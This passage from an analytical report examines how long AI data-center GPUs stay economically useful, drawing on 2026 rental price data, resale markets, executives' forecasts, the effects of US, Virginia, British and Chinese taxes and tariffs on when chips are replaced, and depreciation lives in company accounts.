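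The composite index showed none of that rise. It gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, and many of the prices behind it are public offers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers of on-demand chips usually keep a price fixed for months while the number of unrented chips changes. In a shortage, the chips sell out, and the posted price may not change until later. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026. Most rental business is under private contracts of six months or more, so the one-year series is a better guide to what an owner can earn.

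Rent data is patchier after March. SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April. In May, H100 rents jumped 63 percent in a month, according to data from Ornn, a startup that tracks compute prices, cited in Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later used Ornn's data to compare rents with their level at the start of the year, but news outlets disagree about its H100 result. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a rise of 35 percent, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an October article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 54 percent. Both articles give a range of 9 to 143 percent across all chips, but iXBT describes these figures as increases since January, while Asianet Newsable describes them as the amount by which rents exceeded what steady depreciation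 over six years would predict. At least one outlet probably mislabeled the numbers.

Ornn's data also show that H100 rents fell as much as 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's contract prices were rising. Two respectable indices can therefore move in opposite directions for months.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two hourly prices from mid-October, $2.74 in an index of completed neocloud rentals and a median of $3.53 advertised by 34 providers. Nebius was asking $4.50 at the time. The $2.74 is probably closest to what a typical owner received. It is well above the one-year contract low of the previous October and well below the composite's 2023 peak.

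Renewals in November point the same way. IREN, which owns data centers and rents out the chips in them, told investors that it had contracted H100s at double their original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. This matches what Nvidia's Colette Kress said that month about the best Hopper renewals. Newer chips then became cheaper to rent. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10 percent fall in contract rents for the B300 and GB300 during November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, which cites a December 5 report by Investing.com. (The GB300 is the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips.)

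Comparing prices should become easier because in December S&P Global Energy began publishing daily rental prices for four Nvidia chips, including the H100. It lists on-demand rentals separately from cheaper ones that the provider may interrupt.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips became common. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. AI agents call the model at each of the many steps in a task, so they use far more computing than a chatbot answering a single question. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, largely because of its coding agent. Image and video generation also increased demand, as did the spread of openly available models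 that anyone can run on rented chips.

Supply also tightened. Contract prices for two common kinds of computer memory were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than their added memory costs, so some operators delayed or abandoned planned installations. TSMC's most advanced production lines were also short of capacity. By March, customers had reserved all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. AI developers worsened the shortage of older chips by renewing their H100 leases, in some cases at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Some of these contracts run to 2028.

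SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest here because it sells price data and helps arrange rentals. According to the iXBT article, the published figures do not show what caused the jump in demand or how much shortages of hardware and electricity contributed. Still, a shortage explains why rents rose for nearly every chip model at once, including the A100, while sudden enthusiasm for one new chip would not.

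For an owner short of power, the memory shortage favors keeping an H100, because it raises the capital cost of a new chip. But the shortage also favors replacing the H100: Ornn's data show B200 rents rising by more than 110 percent in 2026, far more than H100 rents.

### Where older chips go

In the usual account, a chip starts by training the largest models, then moves to smaller training runs, inference, and finally batch work, meaning jobs for which nobody is waiting. Benchmarks support some of this. SemiAnalysis measured how many tokens, or pieces of text, each chip could produce per second when running DeepSeek R1, a large open model. When each user received 45 tokens per second, a GB300 produced 8,703 and an H100 produced 739, about one-twelfth as many. At 71 tokens per second per user, the GB300 produced 26 times as many as the H100. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*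 reports that in a related test at 99 tokens per second, each token cost 48 times as much on the H100. The H100 compares best when users can accept slow answers, which is why batch work suits it.

But chips don't always move from training to inference. Very large models run best on racks whose chips share a big pool of memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 268 for a B300. SemiAnalysis found that H100s are still the best value for some training jobs. For work limited by arithmetic speed, a B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and draws 1.4 times the power. A developer may therefore answer customers' requests on its newest racks and keep its H100s for training experiments.

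*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that improved software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. Alpine Macro also argued that for much inference, an operator can use a larger number of older chips instead of the latest ones. This works only if the operator has enough power for them all. iXBT reported that even the V100, released in 2017, can run some medium-sized language models, and that sellers have begun to charge about $200 extra for the version with 32 gigabytes of memory.

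Resale prices suggest that buyers expect several more years of use, but they currently reflect scarcity as much as durability. The price tracker Silicon Data found that A100s and H100s sell for well above what straight-line depreciation over three or five years would imply, according to the Italian site Multiplayer.it. B200s sold for 158 percent of their original price, which nobody would pay for a used chip if new ones were available promptly at the old price. An owner who looks only at A100 resale prices could easily overestimate how long the chips will hold their value.

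### What chip sellers and owners expect

Jensen Huang made the boldest public estimate in October 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin. Multiplayer.it reports that he said the cycle people used to put at four years was probably eight, and perhaps more. Another iXBT article, *Nvidia*, reports the same figures. Huang argued that Nvidia keeps improving the software for chips it has already sold, and that so many companies can use those chips that an owner can easily find another customer.

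Eight years is within the range of five to nine that the failure records suggest for physical life, and Google's oldest TPUs show that a data-center chip can stay busy that long. But the H100 was only four years old when Huang spoke, so for current Nvidia chips the estimate is a forecast. His company also gains if buyers and lenders believe it. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, a large neocloud, announced the same amount for Nebius, and holds an option to buy up to $2.1 billion of IREN's shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*. It can also buy computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, under a $6.3 billion agreement. (Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive 11 days after the announcement.)

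Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips to other AI developers, made a similar case on its third-quarter results call. He argued that better software and models get more useful intelligence out of each watt, so the value of computing per watt will grow. He also said that H100s now rent for more than they did when new. That may be true of particular contracts, but the published averages do not support the claim. The composite index was $6.62 in late 2023, while completed rentals averaged $2.74 in October 2026.

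Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest claim that fits the data better. On the October 12 episode of *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, he explained why Meta owns data centers instead of renting them. Patrick Feeley, who writes a newsletter on business and AI, quotes him as saying that even an H100 had become more valuable over the past year. Zuckerberg expected Meta to keep using its GPUs after writing off their full cost, citing the continuing shortage of compute. Prices for one-year H100 contracts had been at their lowest the previous October, so his comparison started from the bottom of the market. Meta owns one of the largest fleets of Nvidia chips, and high values for old ones make its spending look wiser. But he was describing how Meta would use its own chips and was not trying to sell any.

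Contract prices help check all three. Huang said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion and earns about $40 billion a year. IREN's figures match this only for short contracts. Its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, reported more than $40 million a year per megawatt on a shorter deal but $22 million on a five-year one. At the lower rate, a $50 billion gigawatt would take 2.3 years to earn back its cost, before running expenses. The five-year rate is lower partly because the customer offers certainty and a prepayment that covers about 90 percent of the GPUs' cost, and the two deals may involve different chips. Even so, a gap this large suggests that neither side expects today's short-term rents to last five years.

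### What would shorten economic life again

Kshirsagar, whose earlier post repeated the claim that chips last one to three years, set out the opposing case in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He argued that long economic lives depend on a market for old chips with enough buyers and no flood of new supply. He compared new Nvidia generations to Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. Each generation lowers the value of old chips, in his view, because it offers more computing for the money. He added that where power is scarce, an operator will remove a working chip once a newer one earns several times as much from the same electricity.

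Two of Kshirsagar's claims have not held up. Using rents from December 2025, he wrote that H100 prices had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. But the rent of $2.10 an hour was nearly five times the H100's running cost in the example above, and more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of its full cost. He also expected H100s in power-limited data centers to become uneconomical once Blackwell was widely available. Blackwell has since become Nvidia's main product, but H100 rents have risen. His reasoning about a glut is still untested because there was a shortage in 2026.

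The efficiency gap he worried about is real. A GB300 draws 2.12 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. At that power, it produced 8 to 16 times as many tokens per kilowatt as an H100 in the DeepSeek tests. NVIDIA advertises up to 50 times Hopper's output per megawatt, presumably in the most favorable case. Yet Nebius charges only about 1.5 times as much per kilowatt for a B300 as for an H100. Customers still pay that much for H100s because they cannot get enough new chips, and because much of what they run on H100s is very different from the DeepSeek test.

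If supply caught up with demand, competition could push the price of DeepSeek tokens down to the full cost of producing them on a GB300, which SemiAnalysis puts at 7 cents per million tokens at 45 tokens per second for each user. At that price, an H100 doing the same work would earn about 20 cents an hour, less than half of what it costs to run. The owner would have to use it for other work or turn it off, even if they had spare power.

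There were some signs of surplus by late 2026. In November, SpaceX cut its Blackwell rental price for smaller customers from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. SpaceX began offering them at around $5 an hour, when Ornn's index stood at $6.53. According to 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, brokers told The Information, a technology news outlet, that some AI companies were reselling rented computing time they did not need, and multiyear lease prices had fallen sharply.

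These cuts started from very high prices, and $10 is still more than Nebius's list price for a B300. Musk said that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips, or for work that does not need fast networks, and were rising for large, well-connected clusters. SpaceX owns such clusters, so Musk has an interest in saying this, but the two kinds of capacity may plausibly have separate markets.

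A more worrying sign for owners is that their customers' income may not be keeping up with rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Businesses used more AI, but their spending on it slowed, most of all among the heaviest users. The investor Gavin Baker has argued that cheaper tokens make each GPU hour more valuable because it produces more useful work. That helps owners only if customers' total payments grow, and Phillips's evidence suggests that this growth is weakening.

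A moderate fall in rents could lead owners to keep old chips for longer. In the example, if the rents of both chips fell by a little over 41 percent and the B300's purchase price stayed the same, the B300 would no longer earn enough to justify replacing the H100. The H100's rent would have to fall much further, by about 90 percent, to reach its running cost. A glut would probably also make new chips cheaper, which would weaken the case for keeping old ones.

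RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips*, an analysis of who bears the financial risk of GPUs, forecasts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028 and that rents for older GPUs will then fall toward what they cost to run. Its estimates for those years have wide ranges. If the date is right, H100s installed in 2023 would be about five years old when their owners first had a strong reason to turn them off.

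## Taxes, subsidies and tariffs that change replacement timing

Taxes and tariffs can change the result of the replacement rule because they affect the cost of buying a new chip or keeping an old one. The main US federal tax measure, the immediate deduction that Congress restored in 2025, lowers the cost of a new chip by about 3 percent, which is small compared with recent swings in rents. Virginia's sales-tax exemption is worth more, and a 25 percent tariff on servers would outweigh both.

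### The five-year schedule and the immediate deduction

A company that buys a chip normally deducts the price from its taxable profit over several years, a process called depreciation. US law sets the schedule for tax purposes, regardless of the book life in the company's accounts. Computers are in the five-year class. An edition of the IRS's *Figuring Depreciation Under MACRS* archived in 2013 lists "computers and peripheral equipment" in that class, and the IRS's current *Instructions for Form 4562* put "qualified technological equipment" there too.

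The Internal Revenue Code prescribes a method that puts most of the deductions in the early years. Each year, the company deducts 40 percent of the remaining cost, double the 20 percent rate of an even five-year spread. It switches to equal deductions over the remaining time once those are larger. The rules generally treat equipment as if it arrived halfway through its first year, which halves the first deduction and extends the five-year schedule into a sixth year. On a $100 purchase, the company deducts $20, then $32 (40 percent of the remaining $80), $19.20 and $11.52. It spreads the last $17.28 evenly over the remaining year and a half, deducting $11.52 and then $5.76.

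Congress has often let companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the first year. Companies could deduct 100 percent for equipment installed from late September 2017 through 2022. The share then fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40 percent in 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, made the full deduction permanent for equipment that a company acquires and installs after January 19, 2025, as the IRS (2026) confirmed in Notice 2026-11.

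The law treats chips as acquired when the order for them becomes binding, so a company that signed a binding order in 2024 and installed the chips in mid-2025 gets only the 40 percent rate in the first year. Second-hand chips can qualify for the full deduction, since BDO's *IRS Issues Interim Guidance on Bonus Depreciation Rules* says used property is eligible if it meets certain acquisition rules. Chips used mainly outside the United States don't qualify. California, New York and Massachusetts do not follow the federal rule for state income tax, according to Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, an anonymous legal guide.

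### What the deduction is worth

Suppose a company pays the 21 percent federal rate and values money a year from now at 8 percent less than money today. Deducting a $100 purchase at once saves it $21.00 in tax. If it uses the five-year schedule and also takes the first deduction at once, the present value of the deductions is:

20 + 32/1.08 + 19.2/1.08² + 11.52/1.08³ + 11.52/1.08⁴ + 5.76/1.08⁵ ≈ $87.62

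At a 21 percent tax rate, those deductions save $18.40. The immediate deduction is worth $2.60 more, or 2.6 percent of the price. A company with expensive debt gains more from getting the money early. At a 12 percent discount rate, the advantage is 3.6 percent of the price.

The new law added only $1.56 in 2025, because companies could already deduct 40 percent in the first year. The rules then in place were worth $19.44 on the same purchase. The $2.60 is the gain over the rules that would have applied from 2027, when the first-year allowance was due to end.

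To put the deduction into the replacement rule, multiply the new chip's capital cost K by:

(1 − 0.21z) / (1 − 0.21)

Here z is the present value of the deductions for each dollar spent. With an immediate deduction, z and the multiplier are both 1, so federal tax does not change the earlier comparison of an H100 with a B300. With the five-year schedule, z is 0.876, which raises the B300's capital cost by 3.3 percent, from $1.91 an hour to about $1.97. The rent at which replacing an H100 with a B300 becomes worthwhile rises from $8.15 to $8.21.

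Six cents is less than 1 percent of the $9.50 that Nebius charged for a B300 in October 2026. By comparison, one-year H100 rents rose by almost 40 percent in the five months to March, and B300 contract rents fell by 10 percent in November. A six-cent change would affect replacement timing only if the owner was already close to indifferent.

Cash flow is a stronger reason to expect some effect. The immediate deduction saves a profitable company $21.00 in the first year, compared with $4.20 under the five-year schedule. A company that cannot easily borrow could spend the extra $16.80 on more chips, even though it will have to pay most of that money in tax later.

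A company with no taxable profit gets neither benefit at first. Its deduction creates a loss that it can carry forward to offset later profits. If those profits are three years away, the immediate deduction is worth $16.67 today and the five-year schedule $16.39, so the gain shrinks to about 0.3 percent of the price. Both figures would be lower under a federal rule, ignored here, that lets carried-forward losses offset only 80 percent of a year's taxable income. Many fast-growing neoclouds may be in this position. A profitable leasing company could buy the chips, claim the deduction and charge the neocloud a little less.

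### Selling or scrapping an old chip

After an immediate deduction, the owner has nothing left to deduct on the old chip, so the full price from any sale is taxable. An owner who sells a $100 chip for $50 pays $10.50 in tax. On the five-year schedule, an owner who had taken three deductions would still have $28.80 of cost to subtract from the sale price, and would pay only $4.45. Trading the old chip in doesn't avoid the tax, because the rule that lets owners postpone tax on an exchange now generally covers only real estate.

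Owners are taxed on the income from a chip whether they sell it or keep it, so this tax does not lock them into keeping it. If the chip would bring in future rents worth $50 today after running costs, the tax on those rents is worth $10.50 today, the same as the tax on the sale. An owner who sells pays the tax earlier but also receives the money earlier. The buyer may also be able to deduct the whole $50 at once, which supports second-hand prices and makes it more likely that an unwanted chip goes to a new owner instead of a recycler.

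For each $100 of a chip's original price, an owner on the five-year schedule who scraps the chip as worthless after two deductions can generally deduct the remaining $48 immediately. Deducting it then instead of waiting is worth 77 cents. An owner who deducted the full price in the first year has no such gain. The first-year deduction therefore makes buying a new chip slightly more attractive and scrapping an old one slightly less so.

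An owner can claim the deduction for a new chip without retiring an old one, so the deduction speeds up retirement only when the new chip needs the old one's power or space.

### Virginia's sales tax and Loudoun County's property tax

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. The Code of Virginia's *Commercial and industrial exemptions* exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computers they buy to "upgrade, supplement, or replace" the original ones. To qualify, an operator generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption runs until mid-2035, and operators can extend it to 2040 by investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, or to 2050 with $100 billion and 2,500 jobs.

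The state tax is 5.3 percent, so the exemption saves $5.30 on a $100 purchase, or $4.19 after accounting for the federal deduction the company could have claimed for the tax. That is about 60 percent more than the gain from deducting the chip's cost immediately. In the B300 example, losing the exemption would add about 10 cents an hour to the capital cost.

Data center operators made $33.2 billion of tax-exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. That total includes both equipment for new halls and replacements, so it cannot be used to work out how much older hardware the purchases displaced.

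The exemption may not last until 2035. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reported that state auditors found it returned 22 cents of state revenue for each dollar it cost. Legislators considered a repeal that would take effect at the end of 2026, but they kept the exemption and instead taxed data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Legislators were still divided in October, according to WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026), and a legislative study is due on December 15. If they set a repeal date, owners would have a reason to buy equipment sooner.

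The electricity tax adds about 1.5 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100, which an owner with spare power would hardly notice. Where power is limited, neither the tax nor any other rise in the price of electricity affects the choice between an H100 and a B300.

Property tax falls much less evenly on old and new chips. Loudoun County, where Virginia's data centers are most concentrated, taxes data center computers every year on a percentage of their original cost, and that percentage declines with age. The tax consultancy DMA lists the percentages for 2026 onward as 60, 45, 30, 15 and 10, then 5 for all older equipment. The rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value through 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Henrico County, near Richmond, had a lower rate in 2025 ($2.60), and its percentages declined faster,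 according to the county's development agency, Henrico EDA. The table shows the yearly tax on equipment that originally cost $100.

| Tax year after purchase | Loudoun, 2026 schedule | Henrico, 2025 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.49 | $1.30 |
| Second | $1.87 | $0.78 |
| Third | $1.25 | $0.52 |
| Fourth | $0.62 | $0.26 |
| Fifth | $0.42 | $0.26 |
| Sixth and later | $0.21 | $0.26 |

At an 8 percent discount rate, the first five Loudoun payments have a present value of about $5.60, so the county takes back roughly what the state gives up by not charging sales tax. The property tax on a B300 averages about 11 cents an hour over its first five years. The tax on an H100 bought for $34,000 in 2023 would be about 5 cents an hour in 2026 and half that in 2027, excluding the tax on its share of the server. The tax therefore gives owners a modest reason to keep old chips, and this reason gets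 stronger as the chips age. Neighboring Prince William County charges a higher rate of $4.50.

Loudoun changed its percentages in 2026 to bring assessments closer to market value, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust when a shortage raises resale prices. In 2026, used B200s sold for more than their original price, while the county assessed computers bought the year before at 60 percent of cost.

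Tax dates can also affect when a company replaces its chips, though probably by no more than a few weeks. The county taxes equipment that is on site on January 1, so an owner can postpone the first payment by a year by taking delivery in January instead of December. But a company that installs the chip by the end of its tax year can claim the federal deduction a year sooner. At an 8 percent discount rate, the earlier deduction is worth $1.56 per $100, compared with about 40 cents for delaying the county tax.

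### Tariffs on chips and servers

In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, a law that permits import restrictions on national security grounds. As of December, most AI hardware bound for US data centers was not subject to the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that it covers a narrow band of chips and exempts imports for use in those data centers. As a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of the year.

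The exemption could still end. A review that might remove it was due on July 1, but the government had not published the review by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). That month, *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* (Free Press Journal) described plans for a broader tariff that might include data center servers. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the broader tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* (Law360).

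In late November the administration proposed a separate set of tariffs on 14 economies under Section 301, which deals with unfair trade practices. Servers and most chips are exempt, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*, although technology imports from China could face an extra duty of up to 10 percent. The administration must announce its decision by March 11, 2027. The administration had not yet announced the broader Section 232 rates, but Taiwan had negotiated a rate of zero within a quota and at most 15 percent on imports beyond the quota, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

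A 25 percent tariff could change some replacement decisions. If suppliers passed it on in full and it applied to all the equipment around a B300, it would add 48 cents an hour to the capital cost. The B300 would then have to rent for at least $8.63 an hour to justify removing an H100 that rents for $4.50. Replacement would still be profitable at October's rent of $9.50. If the B300's rent fell by 10 percent to $8.55, the tariff would lead an owner short of power to keep an H100 they would otherwise replace. A 15 percent tariff would add only 29 cents, so replacement at that rent would still be slightly profitable.

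The tariff would also raise the value of chips already in the country, because their owners owe no duty on them. Unlike a deduction or a sales-tax exemption, a tariff reduces purchases and encourages owners to keep old chips. Both effects delay the impact of a rule that covers only new hardware.

### Britain and China

Britain also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, under a policy called full expensing that began in April 2023 and became permanent later that year. At Britain's 25 percent corporate tax rate, the deduction saves £25 on a £100 chip. Second-hand equipment doesn't qualify. A separate allowance covers the first £1 million of purchases a year, new or used, but beyond that a buyer of used chips generally deducts 14 percent of the remaining cost each year. On a £100 used chip, those deductions save tax worth about £17.20 at an 8 percent discount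 rate, leaving out any extra deduction on disposal. The tax saving in Britain is therefore larger for new chips than for used ones by almost 8 percent of the price, while in the US it can be the same for both. An owner in Britain may find it harder to sell old chips locally, and could keep them or export them.

China allows an immediate deduction for equipment that costs up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per item, through the end of 2027. The limit is high enough for many individual servers but may exclude a large rack that a company buys as one machine.

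Chinese local governments have also used subsidies that depend on who made the chip. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers using Chinese chips, and that centers using Nvidia chips did not qualify. This could lead an owner to retire working Nvidia chips early. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, and much of the subsidy may only cover the extra electricity that Chinese chips tend to use for the same work.

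### How companies respond

The most useful general evidence comes from Eric Zwick and James Mahon's *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), which studied more than 120,000 US companies. It compared industries that gained most from larger first-year deductions, because they normally had to deduct equipment costs over many years, with industries that gained less. The deductions had a large effect for a change in when companies pay tax, raising investment in eligible equipment, relative to other investment, by 10.4 percent in 2001–2004 and 16.9 percent in 2008–2010.

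The response is probably weaker for AI chips. Computers already have a short depreciation schedule, so they gain less than most equipment. Zwick and Mahon also found that small companies responded 95 percent more than large ones, and the biggest buyers of AI chips are among the world's largest companies. Companies responded strongly when the deduction saved them cash immediately but not when the savings came later, which suggests that a loss-making neocloud would hardly respond.

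A shortage of chips further limits the effect of a tax break. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so sellers kept much of the benefit. When TSMC and the memory makers are already producing all they can, a US tax break cannot add many chips to the world's total. It may instead raise prices or divert chips to the United States from buyers elsewhere.

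Evidence about purchases doesn't tell us when companies retire old equipment, which also affects coverage, the share of capacity that complies with a rule. Suppose owners hold 100 units of old capacity when a rule begins and then install 100 units that comply, which brings coverage to 50 percent. If a tax break raises purchases by 10 percent and owners keep all the old units, coverage is 52.4 percent. If they instead retire 10 old units to make room, it is 55 percent.

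Research on factories suggests that expansion is a more common response than replacement. Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett and colleagues found in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021) that US manufacturing plants that benefited from larger first-year deductions increased investment and employment, but their productivity did not grow. If the plants had mainly replaced old machines with better ones, we would expect productivity to rise. Data centers differ from factories, though, and a data center without spare power has less room to expand.

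None of these studies measures data centers separately. The closest evidence comes from Virginia's legislative auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. Heckt reports in *JLARC* that the auditors used to assume the sales-tax exemption caused 90 to 100 percent of the state's data center activity. They now assume about 50 percent, based on a statistical analysis of similar exemptions across the country, and expect the exemption's influence to keep falling as electric power and public opposition matter more. Their estimate covers how much companies build in Virginia, including some activity that would otherwise have gone to another state.

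Loudoun's tax returns could provide the missing evidence on retirement. Since 2026, data centers there have had to report the cost of their computers by year of purchase, for the latest year and the five before it. If the county published yearly totals without naming companies, researchers could see how much of the equipment bought in 2025 was still in place in 2028 or 2030. They could compare those figures before and after a change in tax or tariff rates.

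## Reading company accounts for evidence of chip life

Companies that own AI chips have to estimate in their accounts how long their servers will be useful, and most large owners estimate five or six years. These estimates are limited evidence of how long AI chips last, because they are managers' forecasts, they cover many machines that contain no AI chips, and changing them doesn't take any servers out of use.

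### How book life changes profit

The usual method is straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost of a purchase evenly over its book life. If a company buys $12 billion of servers and gives them a book life of six years, it records an expense of $2 billion a year. With a book life of three years, it records $4 billion a year and then nothing. Either way, the expense totals $12 billion, the company pays the cash at the start, and its tax bill is the same. The longer life raises profit before tax by $2 billion a year for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount for the next three.

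Changing the book life partway through has a larger effect at first. Suppose the company starts with a book life of four years and records $3 billion in depreciation a year. After two years, $6 billion of the cost is left. If the company then extends the book life to six years, it spreads that $6 billion over the remaining four, and the yearly expense drops to $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion it would have recorded by choosing six years from the beginning. The accounting rule applies a new estimate only to future years, and Cooper (2026) argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that this makes depreciation less useful as a measure of performance and as a guide to future spending.

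Two companies can also report the same expense while planning to keep their servers for different periods, because depreciation excludes the expected resale value. A company that plans to sell $12 billion of servers at half price after three years records $2 billion a year, as does a company that plans to run $12 billion of servers for six years and then scrap them. The chips may work equally long in both cases. Cooper argues that a book life describes one owner's plan, so different figures at two companies do not prove that either is wrong.

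### Book lives since 2020

Server book lives have risen at all five of the largest US owners since 2020. The table gives them in years.

| Company | Around 2020 | Changes since | Latest dated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 | 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024, back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 | 5–6 (end of 2025) |
| Microsoft | 3–4 | 6 from July 2022 | 6 (November 2025) |
| Alphabet | 3–4 | 6 from January 2023 | 6 (November 2025) |
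| Meta | 3–4 | 4–5 by 2023, 5.5 from January 2025 | 5.5 (2025) |
| Oracle | 4 | 5 from mid-2022, 6 from mid-2024 | 6 (mid-2025) |
| CoreWeave | Not yet public | | 6 (November 2025) |

Other neoclouds are more cautious. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lists depreciation periods of five years for Lambda and four for Nebius. It also notes that the large cloud companies settled on a six-year period before the surge in AI spending. They based that figure mainly on experience with ordinary servers, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

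Amazon is the only company in the table to have shortened a book life. From January 2025 it cut the life of "a subset" of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025, less than half the $3.2 billion that Amazon had cut from depreciation in 2024 by extending the book life of its servers from five years to six.

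Amazon did not identify the subset, but the amounts allow a rough estimate of its size. Before the change took effect, Amazon expected it to cost about $0.7 billion in 2025 on equipment already in place, so the other $0.7 billion must come mostly from equipment bought during the year. Moving $1 billion of new servers from a six-year life to a five-year life adds $33 million a year to depreciation, or about $17 million in the first year if the servers arrive evenly through it. At that rate, $0.7 billion implies about $42 billion of new equipment on the five-year schedule. Amazon (2026) reports that the original cost of all its servers and networking equipment grew by $59 billion in 2025. The five-year life therefore probably applies to a large part of what Amazon now buys, including most of its AI servers.

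Meta moved the other way in the same month, extending the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. It had been using four to five years, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Hudson Labs, which compiles data from company filings, reports that the change lowered Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion. The increase in net income was about 4 percent of the year's profit. The two companies started from different estimates and ended only half a year apart, although Feeley describes them as reaching opposite conclusions about similar equipment.

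There is little sign that any of these companies changed the book life of its AI chips in 2026. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which includes results for the first quarter of 2026, lists no changes after January 2025. Meta (2026) reported no material changes to its accounting policies in that quarter, although a company can revise an estimated life without changing a policy. In May, CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch* said Meta had extended the book life of some non-AI servers to seven years. If so, Meta now accounts for AI servers separately from ordinary ones, as Amazon seems to. In September, Cooper still gave five or six years as the normal range.

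### Michael Burry's charge

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, attacked these estimates in November 2025. He wrote on X that stretching useful lives to boost earnings was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the largest AI infrastructure companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He also estimated that by 2028 this would overstate profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle declined to comment and Meta did not respond.

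Burry argued that companies were lengthening book lives while buying chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every two or three years. His total therefore depends on how much equipment the companies own and how long it actually lasts. In a simple calculation that is not Burry's own model, if equipment lasts three years and its owner spreads the cost over six, the accounts understate depreciation by a sixth of the cost in each of the first three years. An understatement of $176 billion over three years, or about $59 billion a year, would then require roughly $350 billion of such equipment. That is believable, given that CTech put AI infrastructure investment at $725 billion for 2026 alone.

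The assumed life is much more doubtful. If the same $350 billion of equipment lasts five years instead of three, the understatement shrinks to about $35 billion, and if it lasts six years there is none. Burry's figure for product cycles is about right, but an old Nvidia chip can keep earning money after a new one comes out. A month earlier, Kshirsagar had made a similar charge, arguing that long book lives let the cloud companies and their AI partners report healthy profits while charging customers too little, and so lock those customers in before the real costs appear. He assumed that chips last one to three years, but there is little evidence from chip failures to support this.

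The companies that replied mostly pointed to demand. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that customer contracts and the prices of older GPUs were inconsistent with chips becoming obsolete within 18 months, according to Briefly's *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. All three run companies that benefit from long depreciation periods or from confidence in old chips.

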